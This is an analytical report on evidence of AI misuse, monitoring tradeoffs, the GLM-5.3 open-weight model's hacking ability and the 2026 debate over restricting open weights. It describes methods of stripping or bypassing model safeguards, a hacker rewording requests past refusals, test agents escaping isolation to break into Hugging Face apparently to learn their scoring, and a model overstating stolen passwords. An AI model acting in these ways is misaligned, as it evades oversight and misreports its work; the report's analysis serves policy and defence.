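The same four cases could occur if private copies hardly matter, or if they account for twice as many campaigns as hosted models do. Nobody has measured the share in the first column, so a low count cannot show that open weights are safe or that they pose a hidden danger. Picking 1% because open models seem dangerous assumes the conclusion.

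The bias could also hide a change over time. If the share is 2% and 60 of the 200 hosted campaigns move to private copies, the number of known cases falls from 104 to about 75. Misuse would appear to be falling, although criminals are running just as many campaigns as before.

Trends within one provider's data are uncertain too. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on how much the AI had helped, how threatening the user was and how much harm could follow. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but they say better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only banned accounts they had enough detail about,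 and the users of those accounts may not be typical.

Providers' reports can also overstate misuse. Anthropic writes that the cases in its 2026 report are its most notable and not typical misuse. Its logs record what Claude and its users believed they had done, which may differ from what they did. In the espionage campaign, for example, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

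Evidence from victims and courts also has gaps. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 terrorist plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people used AI to help with the planning. The attackers might have killed some or all of these people without AI. Prosecutions concern acts from months or years earlier, so any effect from this year's open models would be slow to appear in them.

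### The case against more monitoring

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans, and a provider that wants to catch misuse has to store at least some of these conversations. Stored conversations can leak, and companies can pass them on. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some of those requests contained sensitive information that customers had entrusted to Moonshot and that ended up on another company's servers.

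Anthropic built a less intrusive automated tool that analyses use while protecting privacy, and used it to find one malware developer. But the company also argues that safe access to advanced biology requires keeping some data. Many hospitals and law firms want a service that keeps none, and the chikungunya platform used that kind of service to hide.

The second problem is that serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning a serious crime. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 criminals and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flags would be right. At ten minutes per flag, ten reviewers would need about a year to check them all. If the service automatically banned everyone it flagged, about 100,000 innocent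 people would lose access.

Human reviewers also struggle to judge work that has both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic searched 30 days of use linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. Anthropic said it banned the scientists who worked on toxins and venoms because they had got round the limits on where people may use Claude. Security work is hard to judge for the same reason, and commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in of summer 2026.

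The third objection concerns the power that monitoring gives to providers and governments. A provider decides what counts as suspicious and can close an account on evidence that the user never sees. Anthropic writes that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments cannot, and that researchers disclose secrets to Claude that are useful for defence. This helps the public when the secret is a weapons programme. But a government could demand the same records to find journalists' sources or political opponents, so a model that nobody can monitor gives dissidents some protection. Anthropic's report describes people who tried to use Claude to build systems for tracking dissidents.

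These objections are weaker against monitoring for a few dangerous activities than against keeping everything. But they don't help much in choosing between hosted and open models, because people who want privacy and people who want to commit crimes can use the same private copy.

### Watching models, computing power or victims

| What someone watches | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost to privacy |
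|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to hosted models | Plans, sometimes before any harm | Private copies and what happens after the model answers | High, since it involves reading what people write |
| Rented computing power | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | The purpose, small jobs, and people's own or stolen machines | Moderate, since customers lose anonymity |
| Outcomes, such as break-ins and fraud | Harm from any model, or from none | Harm that nobody notices or reports, and often which model was involved | Depends on how much of a network or bank account defenders watch |

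Monitoring requests gives the earliest warning of misuse. For example, a model provider may see people writing propaganda posts that a social network usually notices only once they are circulating. Anthropic removed a French advertising agency's account that had produced material for about 70 fake news sites. The network of sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people had responded. When a provider acts early, nobody learns how much harm it prevented. Once a campaign is live, Anthropic has to rely on outside research to follow it.

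Outcome monitoring, unlike request logs and checks on chip customers, works equally well for hosted models and private copies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations at hacked organisations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on the use of Google's own Gemini models. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) summarises the tracker's finding that Google had, for the first time, identified criminals using an exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, which targeted a previously unknown software flaw. Defenders can fix such a flaw without knowing where the exploit came from. But Google could not confirm that AI had helped, because finished code carries no reliable mark of the model that wrote it.

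Combining the sources would fill some of the gaps. In one of Anthropic's 2025 cases, malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. That match connected a conversation to a program that was probably already in use. If incident investigators also recorded any model they found on an attacker's seized computer, researchers could begin to estimate how much misuse involves private copies of models.

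Outcome monitoring suits harms that start small or repeat, such as fraud, because the first victims' reports can protect later ones. It is a poor defence against a single attack that kills many people. The first visible outcome of an engineered virus, for example, might be an outbreak. If the attacker used a private copy of a model, defenders would need to catch the attack at some step between the model's answer and the harm, such as an order for synthetic DNA.

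## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model with advanced hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the market because of its skill at hacking. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that did almost as well in some of the same tests. Its release is the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument that open weights, cheap compute and missing monitoring can make misuse severe.

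### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which offered the model for defensive use only. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The restriction was meant to give defenders time to prepare before attackers had similar models, a period called an adaptation buffer.

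Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Then, on 16 June, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

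The UK's AISI agreed about short tasks, but it found that GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on long simulated attacks. It concluded that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 also cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models. By late June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was arguing that such progress had made the debate about who should have Mythos irrelevant.

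Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners had access during that time.

Some of this ability was deliberate, because Z.AI had the model practise hacking tasks to get better at finding flaws. KrASIA reports that the company's launch post called the hacking skills "emergent", which suggests they were a by-product of better programming. Developers can leave out this practice, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that model kept most of its hacking skill.

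The journalists Baptista and Chen describe three protections that Z.AI added: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is stored in the weights. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

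*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Their restriction is permanent, whereas Z.AI's ended after two weeks. Two weeks is much shorter than the four-month head start that most of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought would reduce the danger from a powerful exploit-writing model. The organisations in Project Glasswing had nearly five months with Mythos Preview, but smaller teams outside the project did not. Z.AI used their exclusion to argue that a few companies should not decide who gets advanced defensive tools.

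### What the evaluators measured

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found that the model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and about four months behind the best American models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Such a lag depends on the choice of tests, because it is estimated by comparing a model with earlier ones that scored about the same. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag for open models in hacking at six to seven months.

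Anthropic published its own results on 29 September. One test, ExploitBench, uses known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. In another test, on 100 randomly chosen tasks, the models had to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

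Low success rates are less of an obstacle here because someone attacking a browser can practise on a private copy, where failed attempts alert nobody, and then use only an exploit that works.

Both of those tests used prepared tasks. Anthropic also had a human expert spend a day using GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

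Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to plan an attack on a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

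| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known browser flaws | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: none |
| Finding known flaws | Z.AI | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Building exploits, with credit for partial progress | Z.AI | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
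| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once | Best open-weight result so far |

According to Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into exploits. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the model Anthropic restricted in April, but by August Anthropic had a better one.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, it had inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training helped it in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing a program with a memorized original can reveal an inserted flaw, but not a real flaw that was in the original all along. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to.

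Memorization cannot explain everything, because the browser flaws in Anthropic's day-long trial were previously unknown. Epoch AI had a similar result with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

This agreement means that readers don't have to rely on Anthropic's word, at least about the model's ability. That matters because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question. It sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give their weights away, so it benefits if customers come to see open models as dangerous. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) calls the commercial interests in the dispute substantial. The programmer who blogs as jyn points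 out Anthropic's financial motive but thinks the company is right in this case.

### How much the safeguards held back

Anthropic tried three simple methods of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests. The methods worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. None worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The simulation did not run any code, so it measured whether GLM-5.3 would help with an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

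Anthropic's researchers also made a version of the model that rarely refuses harmful requests. This took about 2,200 chip-hours, or $4,400, on their first attempt. The original refused more than 90% of harmful requests in a standard test, and the modified version refused about 3%. In two other tests, the modified version refused 2% and 12%. It kept almost all of the original's ability.

The $4,400 is far more than it costs to remove a small model's refusals, but most users will never have to pay it, because several developers published their own versions without refusals within days of the release.

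An attacker might not need a modified copy. Irregular tested the version of GLM-5.3 that Z.AI officially released, and it refused none of the tasks. CAISI had seen much the same in GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Z.AI's models seem to refuse many openly harmful requests but treat technical hacking tasks as ordinary security work. This is useful to honest security testers, but it also means the safeguards may have made little difference to hacking even before anyone tampered with them.

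Malicious fine-tuning could also make GLM-5.3 better at hacking. A ChinaTalk interview with Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, discusses how governments will train models such as GLM and Kimi further, into "billion-dollar cyber weapons". Irregular tested the official release, so its results can't show what such a programme would achieve. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss in a similar way, the model barely got better at hacking, but it was much weaker than GLM-5.3 to start with, and a state could spend far more time and money than OpenAI did.

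### Attacks since the release

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert published a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem alarming, but saw little public evidence that much had changed. If Mythos had leaked in April, Lambert wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. According to Blanco, Lambert also argued that public information linked most existing AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

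Later that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier post but admitted to now being nervous about it. Between the two posts, there was a rush of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", along with more reports of hacking. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were under strain.

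These events do not show that anyone used GLM-5.3 in an attack. The best-known flaws of that month, called PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. Security researchers found them with OpenAI and Google models and reported them so that PHP's developers could fix them, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

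Other evidence is just as hard to connect to a particular model. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this on the day Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, two weeks before the model's weights could be downloaded, so the attackers could not have used them.

Whether the quiet start shows that people exaggerated the danger depends on what they predicted. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. If he meant an immediate disaster, the months after GLM-5.3's release count against his prediction. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe" but gave no date, so a quiet autumn does little to refute that. Lambert concedes that some people in AI safety had described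 the risk reasonably, as a period of instability.

The record is also short, since Lambert's second post came about nine weeks after the release. Attackers can move quickly. In 2017, WannaCry appeared about four weeks after the exploits it used were leaked, and NotPetya appeared within three months. But those attackers had finished exploits for very widely used software. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 has a tool for making exploits and still has to set it up, find a flaw and plan a crime.

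Investigations also take time. Hackers in one campaign that Anthropic described in 2025 had used Claude for nine months, even though every request passed through Anthropic's systems. Private copies of GLM-5.3 give the developer no record of requests, so their misuse is less likely to become known at all.

Another possible explanation is that the model works but other parts of a crime limit the harm. Lambert's example is the Firefox exploit, where an attacker must still create a website, get people to visit it and make money from their files. Similarly, a ransomware gang with only enough staff to negotiate with 20 victims a month would not earn ten times as much if it could break into 200. These limits could weaken if agents took over more of the work, and Irregular's three completed scenarios suggest that agents are beginning to manage several steps in a row.

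### The Hugging Face break-in and the benefit to defenders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model then about a month old, after American models refused to help them investigate the attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain it. The model was useful because its safeguards let it work on exploits, which CAISI had criticised.

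This case is a strong example of how open weights can help, because the need was urgent and the closed alternatives had failed. It is weaker evidence for publishing GLM-5.3, since the older, less capable model was enough. A closed provider could also have helped if it had already approved Hugging Face's security staff to use its model with fewer restrictions. But a company under attack cannot wait for approval, and small organisations may never have applied.

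Z.AI reports that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or serious, including some in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offers free scans to maintainers of open-source programs. Glasswing's total is more than 10,000, but each company counts its own discoveries, and their standards may differ. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

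A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when users install the fix, and jyn considers getting them to do so the hard part. Until then, the fix can increase the risk, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what was wrong. Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3 built an exploit for one publicly known flaw for $20.40. At that price, an attacker could afford to try to exploit every important flaw as it is announced. Chmura had predicted in April that attacks on known but unfixed flaws would increase in the following months.

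The balance between attack and defence therefore varies between organisations. A company that installs fixes within hours gains from every flaw that defenders find, while a hospital that takes six months may be worse off. In the interview, Saxe discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders. But in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he warns that open models let attackers search for unknown flaws unobserved and run long-term frauds with little human supervision. He wants the discussion to move beyond keeping the best models away from attackers.

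### Which of the three conditions held

The first condition, open weights, was fully met from late August. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, the licence allowed people to modify it, and versions that did not refuse requests appeared within days.

Any organised group could afford the compute to run GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, but SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* puts both models in a class of about 744 billion. Depending on the size, a month of continuous use would cost roughly $8,600 to $17,200 at late-November chip rents, which is too much for a teenager but affordable for a ransomware gang. Z.AI has also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which jyn says runs on hardware costing about $5,000 to $15,000.

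Monitoring was only partly missing, because Z.AI and other companies that host the model can monitor their own customers. Nobody knows what share of the model's use takes place on private copies. Many criminals may still use hosted models because these models are convenient and often better, which would fit Lambert's observation that most documented attacks involved closed models.

All three conditions therefore largely held, and the model was highly capable, but by the end of October there was no public proof that it had caused severe harm. This suggests at least that the conditions do not produce a disaster within weeks.

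### What another year could show

The table illustrates how much a lack of known attacks should change someone's mind if they start out thinking the danger is equally likely to be severe or overstated. It lists invented probabilities of seeing each record in the two cases, and the resulting probability that the danger is severe.

| What the record shows | Chance if the danger is severe | Chance if it is overstated | Belief in a severe danger afterwards |
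|---|---|---|---|
| No known serious attack after nine weeks | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| None after a year, with good investigations | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| None after a year, with poor investigations | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| At least one within a year, with good investigations | 60% | 10% | 86% |

With these numbers, the first nine weeks without known cases are weak evidence. A year without known cases would be much stronger evidence if investigators usually find out which model an attacker used, but only slightly stronger if they rarely do.

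The clearest evidence for the argument would be a severe attack in which investigators found GLM-5.3, or a modified copy of it, on the attacker's computers. They would also have to show that the model did something the attacker could not have done with a hosted model or ordinary hacking tools. Several smaller cases could also be persuasive, especially if criminals banned by a provider had switched to private copies and then done more damage than before.

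A general rise in hacking would be weaker evidence, because closed models are improving at the same time and, even before GLM-5.3 existed, Chmura expected attacks to increase. Comparing different kinds of victim would help. If cheap exploits for known flaws are causing the harm, losses should grow fastest among organisations that are slow to install fixes.

The argument would be weaker if investigators spent a year routinely recording the models they found, saw few private copies, and reported no unusual rise in serious damage. A disaster involving a well-protected hosted model would also weaken the case for emphasizing open weights, though it would support the concern about rising ability.

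GLM-5.3 will become harder to study as a separate case. Kimi K3.1 Pro has been available since early November, and an attacker in 2027 will have several open models to choose from. A serious attack with any of them would be evidence about open weights in general, but not about whether Z.AI's decision to release GLM-5.3 made the difference. Investigators could more easily isolate the effect of that decision in attacks that began in September and October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, so server logs and seized computers from those two months deserve particular attention.

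## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights before serious harm occurs

On 24 July 2026, about five weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3, 25 companies and other organisations signed an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Because nobody can withdraw published weights, waiting for demonstrated harm is safe only if small harms come first and prompt governments to act before large ones occur.

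### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google, OpenAI and Amazon followed, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. According to Tech Policy Press, the campaign was a response to hints from US officials that they would soon restrict Chinese open models. The officials had accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output.

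The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They also say that customers who hold the weights can't be locked in to one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many teams can find and fix problems in a model they can all inspect.

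Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's position often follows its business. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position, but within days OpenAI had signed the letter and Anthropic had not.

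Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, which he considers a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. He thinks forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones using them for crime. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

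Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly over whether broad access helps defenders. He thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, particularly in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

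The letter's signatories also support rigorous testing, so the two sides are closer than their public dispute suggested. But Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Mandatory testing would amount to a ban on that model if a government could block its release, but would otherwise only warn people of the model's dangers.

### The rules by December 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights but not restricting the weights themselves. It had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

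Two years later, the strictest American action applied to hosted models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide. The Next Web calls the licence requirement the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had much the same ability.

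In early August the White House completed a framework for testing models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework asks developers of closed American models with leading hacking ability to submit them voluntarily, but exempts American open-weight models. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models. It also opposes exempting them from rules meant to reduce risk, because their ordinary use can cause foreseeable harm.

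The US government has also not banned Chinese open models. As of mid-October, it had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). It relied more on limits to government purchasing and on competition from American models. In November, officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). That month they also issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The chip rules could slow the training of new Chinese models but do not affect those already published.

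China proposed its own export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website or app. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, lists AI technology for generating malicious code among the proposed export bans. Exporting technology for finding software flaws with AI would need a licence. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write malicious code.

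Open releases would get licences automatically and almost immediately. According to the official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the controls would not cover technology that is already public, so the proposals would not affect the existing weights of GLM-5.3. Exporters must register covered transfers from the notice's publication until the final list takes effect. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by 22 October. Public comments closed on 15 November.

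The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining them in August 2026. The Act doesn't forbid open release, but reducing a model's risks is much harder once other people have copies.

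### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander set out the main argument against early restriction in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Alexander writes about AI safety and describes himself as neutral on open weights. He doubts they will be sustainable in the long run, but would wait for that to become clear:

1. People hate paying to prepare for a disaster, but react strongly, and perhaps too strongly, after one begins.
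2. Campaigners should therefore spend their limited influence on early action only where the first small disaster would come too late to help.
3. Criminal hacking and terrorism with open models would start with small disasters.
4. Governments would respond by restricting open weights, long before the worst attacks.
5. An early campaign for a ban would fail against a strong coalition and use up influence that campaigners need for other causes.

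Alexander thinks early action is justified against some dangers, such as a superintelligent AI that wanted to take power, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. He sees hacking differently. He expects it to cause some billions of dollars of damage, followed by panic and a ban, and thinks it implausible that governments would stand by while the internet collapsed.

He notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state actors is zero. He reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so someone mailing anthrax might kill two people instead of one. He expects those two deaths to be enough for a ban.

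Alexander acknowledges that biological attacks could be one serious exception. They are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attempts between the time AI makes an attack twice as effective and the time it makes one a thousand times as effective. He thinks AI would more likely make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. Even if it did not, he expects hacking alone to get people's attention.

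If Alexander is right, harm would lead people to correct the course that early releases had set, and path dependence would matter much less. But this works only if harm rises gradually, people trace it to AI, and a rule made afterwards can still contain it.

### Whether governments respond to early harm

Some history supports him. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The following year, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

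Sexual deepfakes are a less encouraging case. The harm grew in public, and AI was clearly responsible. Yet Civitai took 30 months to ban models of real people, and most of the early laws dealt with images instead of weights. Victims suffered serious harm, but no single event forced governments to act.

The two destructive computer worms of 2017 are a closer test, because the first was the sort of shock Alexander has in mind. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals in May and showed how dangerous an unfixed flaw could be. NotPetya exploited the same flaw about six weeks later and did even more damage. Governments later imposed sanctions on Russia over NotPetya, but they did not ban hacking tools. A dramatic warning may therefore bring a response that is too slow or addresses a different problem.

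Governments also sometimes act before a disaster, which Alexander's theory makes unlikely. The US order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came three days after Fable 5's launch, without any known catastrophe. But it applied to one company's hosted models. On open weights, Alexander's political forecast looks more accurate, since hundreds of companies supported the letter and the White House exempted American open models from testing.

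### Fraud and hacking

Fraud is likely to rise gradually, which gives governments time to respond, but the losses are spread over many victims and may never produce a single shocking event. Fraud is also hard to trace to AI, because a scam letter looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. A later ban on open weights would achieve little, since people already have models that write well enough to deceive. Alexander is probably right that fraud does not justify an early ban, but mainly because a ban would not work well at any time. Banks can keep improving their checks on payments whichever models criminals use.

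Hacking fits his argument better. CyberScoop reports that security experts expect low-level criminals to be among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools. Many of these criminals will make mistakes, leave evidence and get caught before anyone manages a catastrophic attack.

Uren describes such a criminal, a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His instructions were often vague, and the models filled in the technical details. He told them he had permission to test the companies' security. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

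Researchers at OALABS learned all this because the hacker left his working files and his CV on a server he had broken into. A more careful criminal with a private copy of a model would leave much less evidence. The case also involved closed models, so a government reacting to it would have had more reason to restrict those than open weights.

The Hugging Face break-in, one of Alexander's examples of a shock that changes politics, had a similar effect. OpenAI's models carried it out, and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) used the incident to argue against banning foreign open models. Early harm may prompt a response, but not necessarily one aimed at open weights.

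Companies can still contain some of the damage after a hacking attack by fixing the flaws attackers are using, and a ban would slow the arrival of better models in the meantime. This makes waiting to restrict open weights more reasonable for hacking than for biology, though not for an attack that does most of its damage in a few days.

### Rare biological attacks and fast progress

A biological attack might not give any useful warning. The median attack in Alexander's list killed no one, but the danger comes from the rare attack that succeeds. A weapon that spreads from person to person is also much harder to stop than anthrax letters, which harm only the people exposed to them.

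A calculation shows when Alexander's exception becomes serious. Suppose AI doubles the deadliness of an attack at regular intervals and attacks happen at random. Going from twice to a thousand times the original deadliness takes about nine doublings. The table uses invented rates to give the chance that nobody attempts an attack during that time. It also shows how deadly AI would make an attack a year after the first doubling.

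| Deadliness doubles every | Time from 2 to 1,000 times | No attack, if one happens every two years | No attack, if two happen each year | Deadliness after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 11% | Under 1% | 8 times |
| 2 months | 18 months | 47% | 5% | 128 times |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 22% | Over 8,000 times |

With slow progress, a warning attack is very likely. With a doubling every two months and one attack every two years, the chance of getting no warning is close to 50%. Alexander expects AI to encourage more attacks, and two attacks a year would cut that chance to 5%.

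However, an attack counts as a warning only if somebody connects it to AI. If investigators made that connection in a quarter of cases, two attacks a year would produce one recognised warning every two years, and the chance of no warning would return to 47%. A failed attack might also attract little attention. Real progress would probably be uneven, with long periods of little change and then a jump when a model could help with a step that had defeated most attackers.

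Alexander's other reply, that hacking would provoke a ban before anyone attempted a serious biological attack, avoids the problem of rarity. But legislators worried about hacking might write a rule about hacking, which could leave out specialised biological models such as Evo 2 because they can't break into a computer. A restriction prompted by hacking would protect people against biological attacks only if it were much broader.

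### What a ban can do about existing copies

| Who would be affected | Likely effect of a ban in one country |
|---|---|
| Law-abiding companies | Stop using the models and lose their benefits |
| Model-sharing sites | Remove the files, so casual users have more trouble finding them |
| Criminals with private copies | Keep using them, but risk an extra charge if caught |
| Developers in that country | Stop publishing more capable models |
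| Developers elsewhere | Carry on, unless their own governments also act |

A ban on new open-weight releases would do more to stop the next open model than to stop criminals from using the current one. It would prevent the worst harm only if the models already public could not cause it, even after years of further fine-tuning and better supporting software.

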